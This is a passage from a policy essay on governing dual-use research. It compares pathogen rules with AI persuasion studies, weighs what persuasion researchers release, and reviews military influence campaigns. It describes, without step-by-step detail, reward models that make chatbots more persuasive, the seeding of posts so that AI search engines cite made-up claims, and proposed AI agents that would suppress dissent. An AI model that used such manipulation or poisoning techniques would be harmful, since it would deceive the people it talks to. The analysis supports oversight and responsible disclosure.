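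Much of the later argument was about whether to regulate a list of pathogens or any research with a dangerous outcome. In January 2023 the board proposed high-level review of research "reasonably anticipated" to create a more dangerous pathogen (Zimmer and Mueller, 2023). The 2024 policy partly followed this proposal. It was narrower but still increased the number of studies needing special review, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

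In May 2025, a day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to revise or replace it. The NIH then ended its support for dangerous gain-of-function research in certain foreign countries and suspended support for the rest, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came 14 months later and replaced the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 policies. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if significant harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat. The ban also covers work in "countries of concern" and by certain foreign institutions and individuals.

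Researchers must certify in writing whether their project falls within the definition. If it might, they and a committee at their university weigh its risks and benefits, and a new independent body reviews the project before a federal agency can fund it. The body may audit up to a quarter of the certificates that say a project is not covered. Violators can lose their current funding and be excluded from federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

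By late 2026 the new system was still incomplete. The policy required funding agencies to issue guidance within 120 days, by 17 November, although another passage allows departments 180 days. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a tracker of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still advised institutions to watch for this guidance. Projects flagged in 2025 remain paused until the NIH sets its own requirements, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that there are 40 of these projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis is an odd focus for a list meant to prevent catastrophic outbreaks, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

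### How well the system has worked

No one is known to have caused an outbreak by copying a published experiment, but the rules may not be the reason. The panel that reviewed projects under the 2017 framework considered only a handful and allowed almost all of them, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025). Reason, which is critical of the system, argues that the panel should also have reviewed coronavirus experiments in Wuhan that the NIH helped to fund. The NIH maintained that those experiments fell outside the framework's definition of research that required review.

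A short list of reviews could mean that very few projects were dangerous, or that the system missed some, because the agency that wanted to fund a project decided whether to send it to the panel. Outsiders had little chance of finding out which. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the rules, gave the 2024 policy an A minus for clarity but complained that the public would still learn few details of the research under review (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). The new independent body will have to publish an annual report on its recommendations, which should help.

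In Senate testimony, Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH official, called the American system imperfect but arguably the most rigorous in the world. This assessment and the criticism could both be true, since other countries may do less.

The government enforces its rules mainly through funding. The 2026 policy states that a complete ban would need further action by Congress, and it leaves privately funded research to a working group. It still reaches some of that research indirectly, because a university that receives federal life sciences money must check all its projects, whoever pays for them, and report risky ones each year. A company with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to do something similar, though ignoring the advice could count against it if it later seeks a federal grant or contract.

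Researchers have complained about vague wording at almost every stage. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) found that the 2024 policy's ambiguous language was a problem for the biosafety practitioners who had to interpret it. Several experts made the same complaint about the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The government's preparedness office, ASPR (2026), calls the latest policy a "single, clear standard". But Lipsitch says the ways officials could apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive", in a report excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

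The policy's wording supports Lipsitch. It bans research with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, but allows research that "could potentially" have that outcome once the independent body has reviewed it. Suppose experts estimate a 10% chance that an experiment will make a bacterium resistant to a useful drug. Resistance is a potential outcome, but the policy gives no figure for a substantial risk, so a researcher can't tell whether the experiment needs review or is banned.

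Vague rules with heavy penalties also change how researchers behave. Under the older system, a researcher with a borderline project had little reason to report it. Now a researcher who fails to recognise and report an unexpected result could lose funding for years, so the safest course is to report anything doubtful or to study something else. The microbiology society ASM (2026) argues that the policy's broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. If researchers report every borderline project, the independent body may struggle to finish each review within its 90-day target.

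### How far the comparison with persuasion goes

A rule for persuasion research couldn't begin with a list like the one of 15 dangerous agents, because persuasion is an open-ended skill that teachers, doctors and swindlers all use, and researchers don't agree on a list of manipulative tactics. Regulating outcomes, as the 2026 policy does, seems more promising, but the rule would have to describe something narrower than "makes an AI system more persuasive", such as training a model to get people to act against their own interests. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the instruction that worked best was to use facts and evidence, so a rule against increasing persuasiveness could restrict research that makes chatbots more informative.

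Biology also has physical materials to control. Under separate rules described by Harvard Medical School, NIH-funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers starting in July 2027. Someone with only a published paper still needs materials, equipment and skill. But a scoring model for persuasion is a file, so once someone posts it publicly, anyone can copy it without going through a supplier who could refuse.

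The biology rules are weakest for research that most resembles software. The 2026 policy does not ban purely computational research, even when someone uses a model to design a new biological agent, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. The White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, but the policy doesn't call for banning the use of AI in hazardous projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). If the same rules applied to persuasion research, building a trained persuader would be exempt and only using it on people would be covered.

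Data on how people respond is the closest thing persuasion research has to a scarce material. The 2025 reward model needed tens of thousands of conversations, which few fraudsters could pay for. A review before such a project starts could settle who will have access to the data before anyone outside the university has a copy. The H5N1 dispute shows why the review shouldn't wait until researchers want to publish.

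The worst cases in biology and persuasion differ even more. If an experiment had a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a pandemic that killed 10 million people, it would kill 100 people on average, which could justify stopping it even though it would almost certainly be harmless. A pathogen can also escape by accident and spread by itself, whereas a leaked persuasion dataset does harm only if someone uses it. Present evidence suggests that this harm would be more diffuse, such as a fraud ring persuading a few more of its targets. This is a reason to favour review over a ban, at least until someone shows that AI persuasion can do far more damage than current experiments suggest.

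Diffuse harm is also harder to trace. Doctors notice an outbreak, and laboratories can often work out where the pathogen came from. But a victim of fraud is unlikely to know that the fraudster used a scoring model to choose the messages, let alone which university collected the data used to build it. A regulator could wait a long time for proof that a release had done harm, so the lack of proof would be weak evidence that the release was safe.

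Defences also spread differently. Publishing details of a virus can help a few laboratories protect everyone by developing a vaccine or improving monitoring, but publishing a manipulative tactic protects people only if they hear about it and remember it. Attempts to inoculate people against misinformation have had mixed results, and society may take years to adapt in this way. Some defences against AI manipulation, however, could reach people faster than a vaccine, because a developer that learns of a weakness can change its chatbot for all its users at once. Researchers therefore have a strong reason to tell developers what they find, whether or not they publish the details.

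### What a list for persuasion research might contain

A paper in the *Journal of Responsible Innovation* (2024) proposes applying the DURC framework to generative AI. It rewrites the board's seven biological categories for language models and concludes that research on powerful generative AI, including large language models, should count as DURC.

In practice, this would mean testing models for deliberate abuse, having independent people look for unintended harms, checking training data, and adding hidden watermarks to AI-generated text. It would also mean agreeing how to divide responsibility among developers, the companies that deploy their models, and users. The proposal does not call for a ban, and it warns against controls so strict that they make chatbots avoid important topics.

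The paper acknowledges that biologists struggled to apply guidelines that asked them to consider "highly unlikely but still credible" scenarios. Funding rules would also have little effect on AI companies, which mostly don't depend on government grants. The paper still argues that the label would have political value because it would show that governments take the technology's effects on society seriously.

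The label would be more useful if it covered less. A category that includes nearly all research on large language models can't help a reviewer to decide which projects need attention. The Fink report's committee picked out seven kinds of experiment from the whole of biology, and persuasion research could have a similarly short list. The following draft is an illustration and has no official standing. A project would need extra review if it was reasonably likely to:

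1. train a model to change people's beliefs or behaviour, using measured human responses as the reward;
2. produce a large set of conversations matched to each person's beliefs or behaviour before and after;
3. predict from personal data which individuals are easiest to persuade, or which argument will work on each of them;
4. make manipulation harder for people or software to detect;
5. find ways to defeat warnings, corrections or other protections;
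6. make a system better at exploiting people who are especially vulnerable, such as children or people in debt;
7. automate a whole campaign, from finding targets to following up with them.

Some of these have counterparts in the biological list. Defeating warnings resembles making a vaccine ineffective, and exploiting vulnerable people resembles increasing a population's susceptibility to a disease. The persuasion list leaves out collections of messages labelled with tactics, ordinary cue detectors and short prompts, because they add little to what a manipulator can already do.

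The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues would need review under the first two items, which seems right given its reward model and the data behind it. The transcripts and surveys from the experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which an assistant covertly argued about basic income, might fall under the second item. But the hidden instruction had so little effect that a reviewer could probably approve the project quickly.

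The DISARM study would also qualify, because Smith and colleagues had to disguise their chatbot better to test their warnings. Much good defensive research would meet the fourth or fifth item in the same way. If qualifying led to a ban, as it does under the 2026 biology policy, some of the most useful work in the field would stop. Reviewers could instead ask whether a less capable manipulator would answer the same research question, and who needs access to the manipulator afterwards.

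The draft also has the vagueness that biologists complain about. "Large" in the second item needs a number, but any number would be somewhat arbitrary. A limit of 10,000 conversations would cover the reward model's training data but not the same team's fine-tuning set of about 9,000 persuasive conversations. A team could also avoid the limit by splitting a bigger set into several releases. Reviewers would need worked examples and some discretion. They should publish how many projects they considered and what they decided, so that outsiders could tell whether the reviews were catching any risky projects.

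A list enforced through research grants would miss a lot of relevant work. For example, a company that trains its sales assistant on what customers buy is doing what the first item describes, possibly with far more data than any university has. The company may never apply for a grant, and it may not consider the work persuasion research.

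## What should researchers publish, and what should they withhold?

Persuasion researchers usually decide for themselves what to release. Teams with similar material have made very different choices, and the warnings in their ethics statements have often had no effect on what they published.

### What recent teams released

The 2025 study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues produced material that would be very useful to a manipulator: tens of thousands of conversations matched to changes in opinion, and a reward model trained on them. In the preprint, the team said that all its code and replication materials were public. In *Science*, it specified that the public files contain aggregated data and analysis code, and that it had withheld the raw conversations to protect participants' privacy. The reward model can't be downloaded either, because the team made it by fine-tuning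 GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, which lets customers train and use a version of the model but keeps the weights (the numbers that make up the model) on the company's computers.

The team warned that people with little computing power could use the same technique to make small open models highly persuasive, for example to promote radical ideologies. But it gave only privacy as its reason for withholding the conversations. Misuse became a stated reason in 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues released only 24 of the transcripts, about one in 790, from their comparison with human persuaders.

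Two months earlier, several of the same researchers had said in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) that all their code, data and replication materials were public. "Data" can mean anything from a spreadsheet of survey answers to every message people sent, so such statements are hard to compare without opening the files.

Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) published all the code, transcripts, audio and video for DeepDebater, the system they describe in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*. DeepDebater uses groups of AI agents to research and write both sides of a competitive debate, drawing on more than 3 million pieces of evidence from school and college tournaments. An animated face can deliver the speeches. The team urged readers to run the system at home because it is "extremely entertaining".

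DeepDebater won 17 of 20 simulated debates against human-written cases, judged by Google's Gemini, and five debate coaches preferred its arguments to human ones. But nobody measured whether it changed a listener's mind, so the evidence doesn't yet support calling it "superpersuasive". The release gives a propagandist a convenient research tool, but no data on what persuades people.

*I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) shows the gap between warning and release most clearly. Dönmez and Falenska had three older language models reply to posts on r/changemyview, the Reddit forum from the Zurich experiment, and compared the replies with human comments that had changed the poster's mind. Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust in the poster, often with a phrase like the one in the title. In 83 of 100 comparisons, most crowd workers thought GPT-3.5's reply was more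 likely to succeed than the human one.

Dönmez and Falenska write that developers could use their findings to make models more persuasive to particular groups for harmful purposes, and they "advise against such efforts". Their code and data are on GitHub. The release was probably harmless, because the crowd workers were only guessing what would change someone else's mind and the Reddit posts were already public. The ethics statement would have been more useful if it had given these reasons, since manipulators will ignore the advice.

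Hoang and colleagues acknowledge a "dual-use dilemma" in predicting persuasion and call for safeguards and continuous monitoring, but they don't say who should provide them. They also don't say whether their classifier is available. That hardly matters, because a competent programmer could rebuild most of the system from the public Reddit data and the paper, which includes the prompts and even the number of decision trees.

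Jaipersaud and colleagues consider the risks of their work minimal because they built neither a model that writes persuasive text nor a new dataset. But they add that their findings about personality could help someone target people. For instance, extraverted people seemed more responsive to emotional appeals, though the researchers treat this result cautiously.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies manipulation of AI search engines, which answer questions by summarising web pages. The team invented a concept and posted about it on sites that the engines often cite. Eight of ten engines cited the posts within a week. The team also paid a marketing service $14 to publish 13 posts about another made-up topic, and one engine cited them within an hour. The team published these results and reported the weaknesses to the affected parties.

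| Study | What the team released | Reason or warning it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Code and aggregated data, but no raw conversations | Participants' privacy |
| *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* | Code, data and replication materials | None in its data statement |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Code, data, prompts and 24 transcripts | Other transcripts contain personal data and could train persuasion models |
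| Akbulut and colleagues | Materials for repeating the study | Lets others run the same kind of test |
| Hoang and colleagues | Prompts and a detailed method | A "dual-use dilemma" |
| Jaipersaud and colleagues | Method and example conversations | Minimal risk, since there is no new persuader or dataset |
| Dönmez and Falenska | Code and data | Advice against misuse |
| Roush and colleagues | Code, transcripts, audio and video | Easy to run and entertaining |
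| Liu and colleagues | Findings and method | Helps search companies check their sources |

### The case for openness

Other researchers can't properly check a result without the material behind it. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, the number of checkable claims, as counted by a language model, explained most of the difference in persuasiveness between groups. Researchers need the transcripts to check whether the model counted correctly and whether something else in the conversations persuaded people.

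Openness may also help defenders more than it helps attackers, because attackers have other ways to learn. A fraud ring can try two scripts on its victims and keep the one that brings in more money. A consumer charity can't experiment like that and seldom has the budget for a large study with volunteers, so published data may be the only data it has.

Publication also warns the public. In LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, Ben Tappin, who co-led the 2025 study, says policymakers and the public need to be "clear-eyed about both its potential and its limitations". The limitations matter too, because if researchers published only alarming headlines and withheld the details, people might come to believe that chatbots can talk anyone into anything.

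Secrecy can also concentrate power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies building the most persuasive systems could tilt public debates by deciding which positions their models argue for. These companies can study persuasion in their own products whether or not universities publish. If universities kept their findings secret, regulators and small campaign groups would know less, while the companies would lose almost nothing.

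These are good reasons to publish findings and methods, but weaker reasons to release a trained model that persuades people. A charity can learn, without having such a model, that scammers gain trust by offering lots of accurate detail. Defenders may outnumber attackers, but every defender has to read the research and act on it, while one attacker with the model can contact thousands of people.

### Which weaknesses can defenders fix?

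In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examine when publishing research that someone could misuse helps defenders more than attackers. Publication helps attackers less if they would get the knowledge anyway or lack the skill and resources to use it. It helps defenders more if it brings many new people to work on the problem, and if a good solution exists and can spread quickly and cheaply.

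Software security often meets these conditions. A researcher who finds a flaw typically tells the software's maker, gives it a set time, often 90 days, to fix the flaw, and then publishes. The deadline pressures slow companies to act, and the fix can reach millions of computers quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against simply copying this practice, because AI misuse may exploit weaknesses in people and institutions, which are much harder to fix.

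Readers who learn that chatbots persuade by piling up facts can't fix the weakness as they would update software, but some protection is possible. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. However, a similar warning made little difference in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive. Perhaps people care more about a speaker's motives than about whether the speaker is a machine, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

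Fraudsters won't display a disclosure notice on their chatbots, and even a notice that works has a drawback. The chatbot in the disclosure study relied mainly on accurate information, with 95.7% of its claims scoring above the accuracy threshold. A notice that makes people resist such a chatbot may protect them from a one-sided case, but it may also make them discount true claims they would have benefited from believing.

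The weakness described in the AI search study is much closer to a software flaw. A search company can fix it by no longer trusting sites where anyone can open an account and post within minutes. Of the 22 publishing sites that Liu and colleagues tested, 15 had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting. It makes sense to tell the search companies about this before the public. The same goes for a prompt that gets a commercial chatbot to promote conspiracy theories, since its developer can retrain the model to refuse.

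An embargo does much less good when only the public can respond to a finding. Suppose researchers discover that lonely people are especially likely to trust a chatbot that remembers small details about them. No company can cure loneliness during a 90-day embargo, but the makers of companion apps could change how their apps use memory, so the researchers should tell them about the finding. Users and their families need the warning too, because fraudsters can also keep track of small details.

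### What a delay can buy

A delay is most useful when people can use the time to protect themselves. Suppose a company finds a mathematical weakness in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and a newer standard doesn't have it. The company could announce that the weakness exists but keep the method of attack secret while everyone moves to the newer standard.

Once people have moved from a broken encryption standard to a safer one, publishing the method for breaking the old one would be much less dangerous, though it might still help someone who has stored old encrypted messages. Persuasion has no safer standard for people to adopt. A team that withholds a persuasion model "until society is ready" can't say when that will be, and may end up withholding it indefinitely without deciding to.

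Delaying publication also does little good if someone else soon makes the same discovery. The owner of a popular chatbot or a government with enough money could repeat a university's work on persuasion. A small fraud ring would find it harder, because training a persuasion predictor takes technical skill and responses from thousands of people.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 shows why such data matters. In February 2019, the company announced a language model with 1.5 billion parameters but published only a much smaller version because it was worried about fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent graduates of Brown University had already built a similar model using about $50,000 worth of computing.

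OpenAI's caution in releasing GPT-2 now looks excessive, since anyone can download far more capable models and GPT-2's long replies tended to wander off the subject. But the company was right about where the technology was heading, as propagandists now use language models to produce articles and posts. The delay kept the full model from other researchers for a few months, but it also gave them time to study how well software and people could recognise its text.

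The delay couldn't have lasted much longer, because GPT-2 was trained on web pages that others could also collect. Records of how people respond to persuasion are much harder to replace, so withholding them may work for longer. That advantage will shrink if simulated listeners become good enough to replace human participants.

### Sharing with some people

Vetted access is a compromise in which researchers share sensitive material only with people who have a good reason to use it. Most of the scientific benefit of a transcript collection probably comes from a few dozen teams who would study it closely. If those teams can check the results and test new detectors, withholding the collection from everyone else sacrifices relatively little of that benefit.

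The simplest way to share transcripts with approved researchers is to have them sign an agreement and download the file, but a careless recipient can still lose it. It is safer to let them analyse the transcripts on a protected computer system that they can't copy text out of, as archives already do with medical and tax records. Such a system needs money and staff, though, even after the research grant ends. A promise to share "on request" also means little once the person who answered the requests changes jobs.

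Deciding who gets access is also difficult, as the H5N1 dispute showed. A rule that admits only well-known universities would be easy to run but would exclude journalists, small charities and many researchers in poorer countries. It would also hurt the science, because people who know the countries studied need to be able to examine the data. Akbulut and colleagues found that results from India differed substantially from those in Britain and the United States. A company that controls access to its own research might also turn away critics.

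For a scoring model, the owner could keep the weights private and score messages that others submit. The owner would need to limit use strictly, because a manipulator would use the model to select replies. A chatbot that scores 12 candidates for each of seven replies needs 84 scores per conversation. With a limit of 500 scores a day, a researcher could still test 500 messages, but a fraudster could complete fewer than six such conversations.

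Even within the limit, one account could collect 182,500 scored messages in a year, which might be enough to train a rough imitation of the model. The owner therefore has to know who the users are and look for suspicious patterns, such as many slightly different versions of the same request for money.

Giving less precise scores would reduce a manipulator's gain only modestly. Suppose the service returns only "low", "medium" or "high", and the candidates are spread evenly across the three bands. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, a manipulator who chose any reply rated "high" would still get about two-thirds of the gain from choosing the best of 12.

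### Deciding not to build a predictor

Some researchers may conclude that they shouldn't build outcome predictors at all, because they would have to guard the files for the next 20 years. However careful they are, a departing employee could take a copy, hackers could steal one, or a government could demand one.

Defenders can also do much of their work without a tool that predicts how persuasive a message will be. A company comparing two chatbots can test both on people, which gives a more trustworthy result than a predictor would. A predictor is most useful when there are too many messages to test, as when a platform has 100,000 false posts to answer. Even then, the number of people who have seen each post may be a better guide to which ones to answer first than its predicted persuasiveness.

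The main argument against abstaining is that researchers could hardly have learned how much a reward model could help a small open model without building one. The answer matters to anyone who hopes that commercial safeguards will contain the problem.

The second team to build a persuasive model learns less than the first. Researchers who propose a more powerful one should be able to name a question that existing results leave open and a weaker model couldn't answer. "How persuasive can we make it?" is a poor reason if the answer will mainly help people who want to make it more persuasive. "Can a predictor trained on political conversations recognise investment fraud?" is better, because a negative answer would reassure people and a positive one would help banks know what to prepare for.

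If universities stayed out of the subject altogether, companies could still train predictors on their own sales conversations, and nobody independent would be able to judge the companies' claims about their systems.

### One predictor, four decisions

Suppose a university team has built a predictor to help banks decide which scam messages to warn customers about first. The team paid 50,000 adults to talk to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to move imaginary savings. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how likely they were to agree, from 0 to 100. The team then trained the predictor, an open model, on the transcripts and ratings. When the predictor chooses the best of 12 replies, the chatbot's average effect rises from 6 points to 8.

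The data were expensive to collect. Participants in the 2026 comparison with human persuaders earned about £12 an hour. At that rate, paying 50,000 people for 15 minutes each would cost about £150,000, before any fees to the recruitment company. Anyone who gets the transcripts with the ratings saves that money and months of work.

The team should publish the finding, including the 2-point gain and any models on which the predictor failed. If it kept this secret, banks might underestimate small open models or waste money preparing for much larger effects. Another university might also spend a further £150,000 and expose another 50,000 people to a manipulative chatbot to learn the same thing.

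Findings about particular groups need more care. If recently widowed people respond unusually strongly to one kind of reply, the team should tell banks and bereavement charities and publish a general warning. The warning can leave out the wording that worked best. Leaving it out makes the result harder to check, so other researchers should be able to see the exact wording once they have been vetted.

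The team should also publish nearly all its code. Training a model on labelled text is routine, and an AI coding agent could write the script quickly, so withholding it would protect almost nobody. It would also stop others from seeing how the team excluded participants or calculated the effect. Mistakes in steps like these led to the expression of concern about the 2024 conspiracy study. The team should withhold only a finished program that connects to a messaging account, generates replies and sends the best one automatically, since other researchers don't need it to check the result.

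The rated transcripts should stay private, because they would let a fraud ring train its own predictor. The team can publish measurements from every conversation, such as its length and number of claims, along with a small random sample of transcripts from people who agreed to publication. A random sample is better than the best examples because it shows readers how ordinary conversations went. Approved researchers could study the rest on a protected system.

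This restriction would harm science the most. People who build detectors would have no easy access to a rare record of manipulation that worked, and most readers would have to trust the team's description of what the chatbot did. Publishing the transcripts without the ratings would be a weak compromise, because participants often make it obvious when they have agreed. Someone could restore many of the missing ratings with a method like the persuasion probe of Jaipersaud and colleagues, which needed very few training examples.

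The team shouldn't release the predictor's weights either, at least at first. Instead, the team could score a limited number of messages for banks and approved researchers. Others then couldn't examine how the predictor works, and a bank might hesitate to send customers' messages to a university. If that becomes a serious obstacle, the team could give a copy to a few banks under contract, though each extra copy would make a leak more likely.

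Further tests could justify a different decision. If the predictor added only about 0.6 points, as the 2025 reward model did on commercial models, releasing the weights would help a fraudster very little. The ratings also record what people said they would do with imaginary money, which may be a poor guide to what they would do with their own. Hackenburg and colleagues note that in the experiments on political action, an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be uncorrelated. The team would have less reason to guard the predictor if it were useless for real transfers, but if it predicted them well, the team should tighten access and perhaps delete the weights once the banks had what they needed.

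The team should set a date to review its decisions, perhaps a year after publication, and say publicly what would change its mind. It can release a withheld file later, but it can't take back one that thousands of people have downloaded. It also needs to make most of these plans before recruiting anyone, because participants have to know who might read their conversations before they agree to take part.

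## Who oversees military research on influence?

Armed forces study how to resist influence and how to exert it, often in the same programme. In the United States, a military-funded study of people has to pass more ethical review than most civilian studies. A military campaign can use the same methods on millions of people abroad without that review, and in 2020 commanders went ahead with such a campaign despite objections from American diplomats.

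### Programmes for detecting and persuading

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, began a large programme on influence in 2011. Its call for proposals, *Social Media in Strategic Communication (SMISC)* (2011), offered about $42 million over roughly three years. Researchers were to detect and track ideas and deceptive messages on social media, recognise organised persuasion campaigns, identify the participants and measure the effects, and answer an adversary's operations with counter-messages.

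The last goal, counter-messaging, went beyond detection because counter-messages have to persuade people. DARPA listed bots and automated content generation among the technologies for it. Contractors also had to develop measures of how well influence operations work, which are as useful for planning a campaign as for assessing an enemy's.

DARPA combined these goals because spotting a rumour achieves little if officials cannot answer it. It described an incident in which a rumour about someone's location spread online and people began calling for others to storm the place. Officials who happened to be monitoring social media posted messages that dispelled the rumour, and nobody attacked.

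DARPA suggested testing the software on a closed social network of 2,000 to 5,000 people who had agreed to take part in experiments. A red team, playing the adversary, would run influence operations inside the network for the other teams to detect. In 2015, teams from the programme competed to find known "influence bots" in Twitter discussions of vaccination.

The programme is now complete. DARPA's later summary, *SMISC*, gives the programme's aim as countering deception "with truthful information". The goals in the 2011 call did not include that condition.

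DARPA's later programmes put more emphasis on analysis. When DARPA (2021) introduced INCAS, the programme's manager, Brian Kettler, said that adversaries exploit true information as well as misinformation, and that American analysts needed automated tools to make sense of their campaigns. According to the programme page, DARPA's *Influence Campaign Awareness and Sensemaking*, analysts had been relying on digital marketing tools, which can't explain or predict how people respond to geopolitical messages. A better tool would help an analyst see which Russian messages were gaining support and among whom, but a propagandist could also use it to choose an audience.

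DARPA's Semantic Forensics programme (SemaFor) is more clearly defensive. Its tools are meant to detect inconsistencies in images, audio, video and text, such as mismatched earrings on a computer-generated face, and to identify where a fake came from and whether someone made it to deceive. In 2024 DARPA released many of these tools publicly. A forger could use them to check a fake before releasing it, but not to decide what to fake.

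NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga has studied influence since 2014. Its sponsoring countries fund and direct it, and it is outside NATO's chain of command. In 2019, Wired reported that the centre's researchers had used fake Facebook pages and groups to target soldiers during a military exercise. For about $60, they identified roughly 150 soldiers, located several battalions and got some soldiers to leave their positions against orders. The experiment gave commanders good reason to worry about social media and showed how cheaply an enemy could do the same.

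The centre had also taken lessons from SCL, a British contractor that sold audience research and training to armed forces, including Britain's. Canada paid for a course that SCL ran in Riga in 2015 on countering Russian propaganda. SCL became notorious in 2018 because its offshoot Cambridge Analytica, which worked for political campaigns, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent.

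A committee of the British House of Commons examined SCL during an inquiry into disinformation. In its final report in February 2019, the committee warned that although SCL and its associated companies had gone into administration, other companies were doing very similar work. The committee could question witnesses and publish documents, but it could only recommend new rules. Even if a defence ministry stops hiring a contractor, the contractor's staff can still sell what they know to someone else.

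### What US special operations forces want from AI

US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) has long led American military propaganda online. *Pentagon Document* (The Intercept, August 2025) described a list of technologies that SOCOM hoped to buy within five to seven years. One was a system of AI agents that would read and analyse online discussion, then respond with messages that suited the command's objectives. SOCOM also wanted the ability to "suppress dissenting arguments" and to produce source material that could be cited in support of friendly arguments.

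SOCOM wanted to try out campaigns on simulated people first, and eventually on models of entire societies. Because language models are easily persuaded, an officer who relied on such a simulation might expect a campaign to work much better than it would.

The most troubling request concerned people who try to discredit SOCOM's messages. The command wanted access to their "profiles, networks, and systems" so it could write messages to influence them individually. These people could include a journalist or a university team that had exposed one of the command's campaigns.

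A SOCOM spokesperson told The Intercept that the Pentagon's rules on AI require human oversight and decision-making, and that the command's online operations comply with the law and do not target the American public. Human oversight could mean that an officer approves every message or only the general plan. If AI agents wrote 10,000 replies a day and officers spent 30 seconds on each, checking them all would take more than 80 hours of work a day, so officers would probably check only a sample.

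The wish list does not show that SOCOM has bought or built such a system. *Channeling Augustus*, a paper from the Washington research centre CSIS, also argues for using AI agents in offensive information operations, largely to work out whom to address and when. The first step it describes is to map a target country's online discussion, including which accounts post meaningful content and how influential they are. An analyst looking for hostile campaigns would need much the same map, and GoLaxy's documents describe such a map of Taiwan.

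### Campaigns that outsiders exposed

In August 2022, the Stanford Internet Observatory and the analysis company Graphika published a report on pro-Western accounts linked to the Pentagon. Twitter and Meta had removed well over 100 of them for breaking rules against manipulation. DiResta, who co-wrote the report, writes in *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (2026) that the accounts used AI-generated profile photos and coordinated their posts, but that almost nobody engaged with them. Some of the accounts spread wild rumours, such as a claim that the bodies of Afghan refugees had come back from Iran with organs missing.

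A month later, the Washington Post reported that Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's policy chief, had ordered military commands to review their online influence work. DiResta says officials were worried about the methods as well as the false claims, because fake accounts could damage American credibility even when their posts were true.

Two years later, Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) revealed the worst of these campaigns, in which the US military used fake accounts to turn people against Chinese vaccines and medical aid. The campaign began in spring 2020 in the Philippines, where Reuters found at least 300 accounts that matched descriptions given by former officials. One post in Tagalog read, "COVID came from China and the VACCINE also came from China, don't trust China!" In Central Asia and the Middle East, other accounts suggested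 that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin and that Islamic law might therefore forbid them.

The military was partly responding to Chinese officials, who had suggested without evidence that an American had brought the virus to Wuhan. It also feared that China would gain goodwill by donating vaccines. But Sinovac's vaccine was the main one available in the Philippines for about a year, and by June 2021 only 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people were fully vaccinated. Reuters could not establish how many people had seen the posts or whether anyone had died because of them. Filipinos already had other reasons to distrust vaccines, including an earlier controversy over a dengue vaccine.

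At least six senior State Department officials objected to the campaign, saying a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear. In the summer of 2020, Facebook executives warned the Pentagon that their staff had easily identified its fake accounts. The Pentagon promised to stop spreading propaganda about COVID but did not keep the promise. The executives then complained to the new Biden administration, whose National Security Council ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messages in spring 2021, but some deceptive posts about COVID continued into that summer.

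In 2024 the Philippine Senate held a hearing on the campaign and asked the United States for an explanation. The Pentagon replied that it "did message Philippines audiences questioning the safety and efficacy of Sinovac", according to a document quoted by the Inquirer. The Star's *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) reports that the Pentagon called the campaign "misaligned with our priorities" and said it had greatly improved its oversight since 2022. The public learned of the admission only because Reuters obtained the document, which neither government had released.

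Two other NATO members used military information units on their own populations in 2020. In Canada, a military command planned a campaign to shape public behaviour early in the pandemic without cabinet approval. The head of the armed forces stopped it. According to the Ottawa Citizen, a retired general who investigated concluded that commanders had seen the pandemic as an opportunity to practise these techniques. Later that year, soldiers in Nova Scotia forged a provincial government letter about wolves for a training exercise, and it reached residents and alarmed them.

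The Dutch case mainly involved monitoring, not persuasion. An army unit called the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre collected online information about Dutch society and wrote reports on protest movements and misinformation. The defence minister halted its work in November 2020, after the newspaper NRC exposed it, and an independent inquiry later found that the unit had lacked a legal basis. Reading what citizens say is surveillance if the army has no authority to do it. The unit's staff may still have thought of it as defensive research, since an army can't recognise false rumours about a pandemic without knowing what people are saying.

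### From fake accounts to advertising

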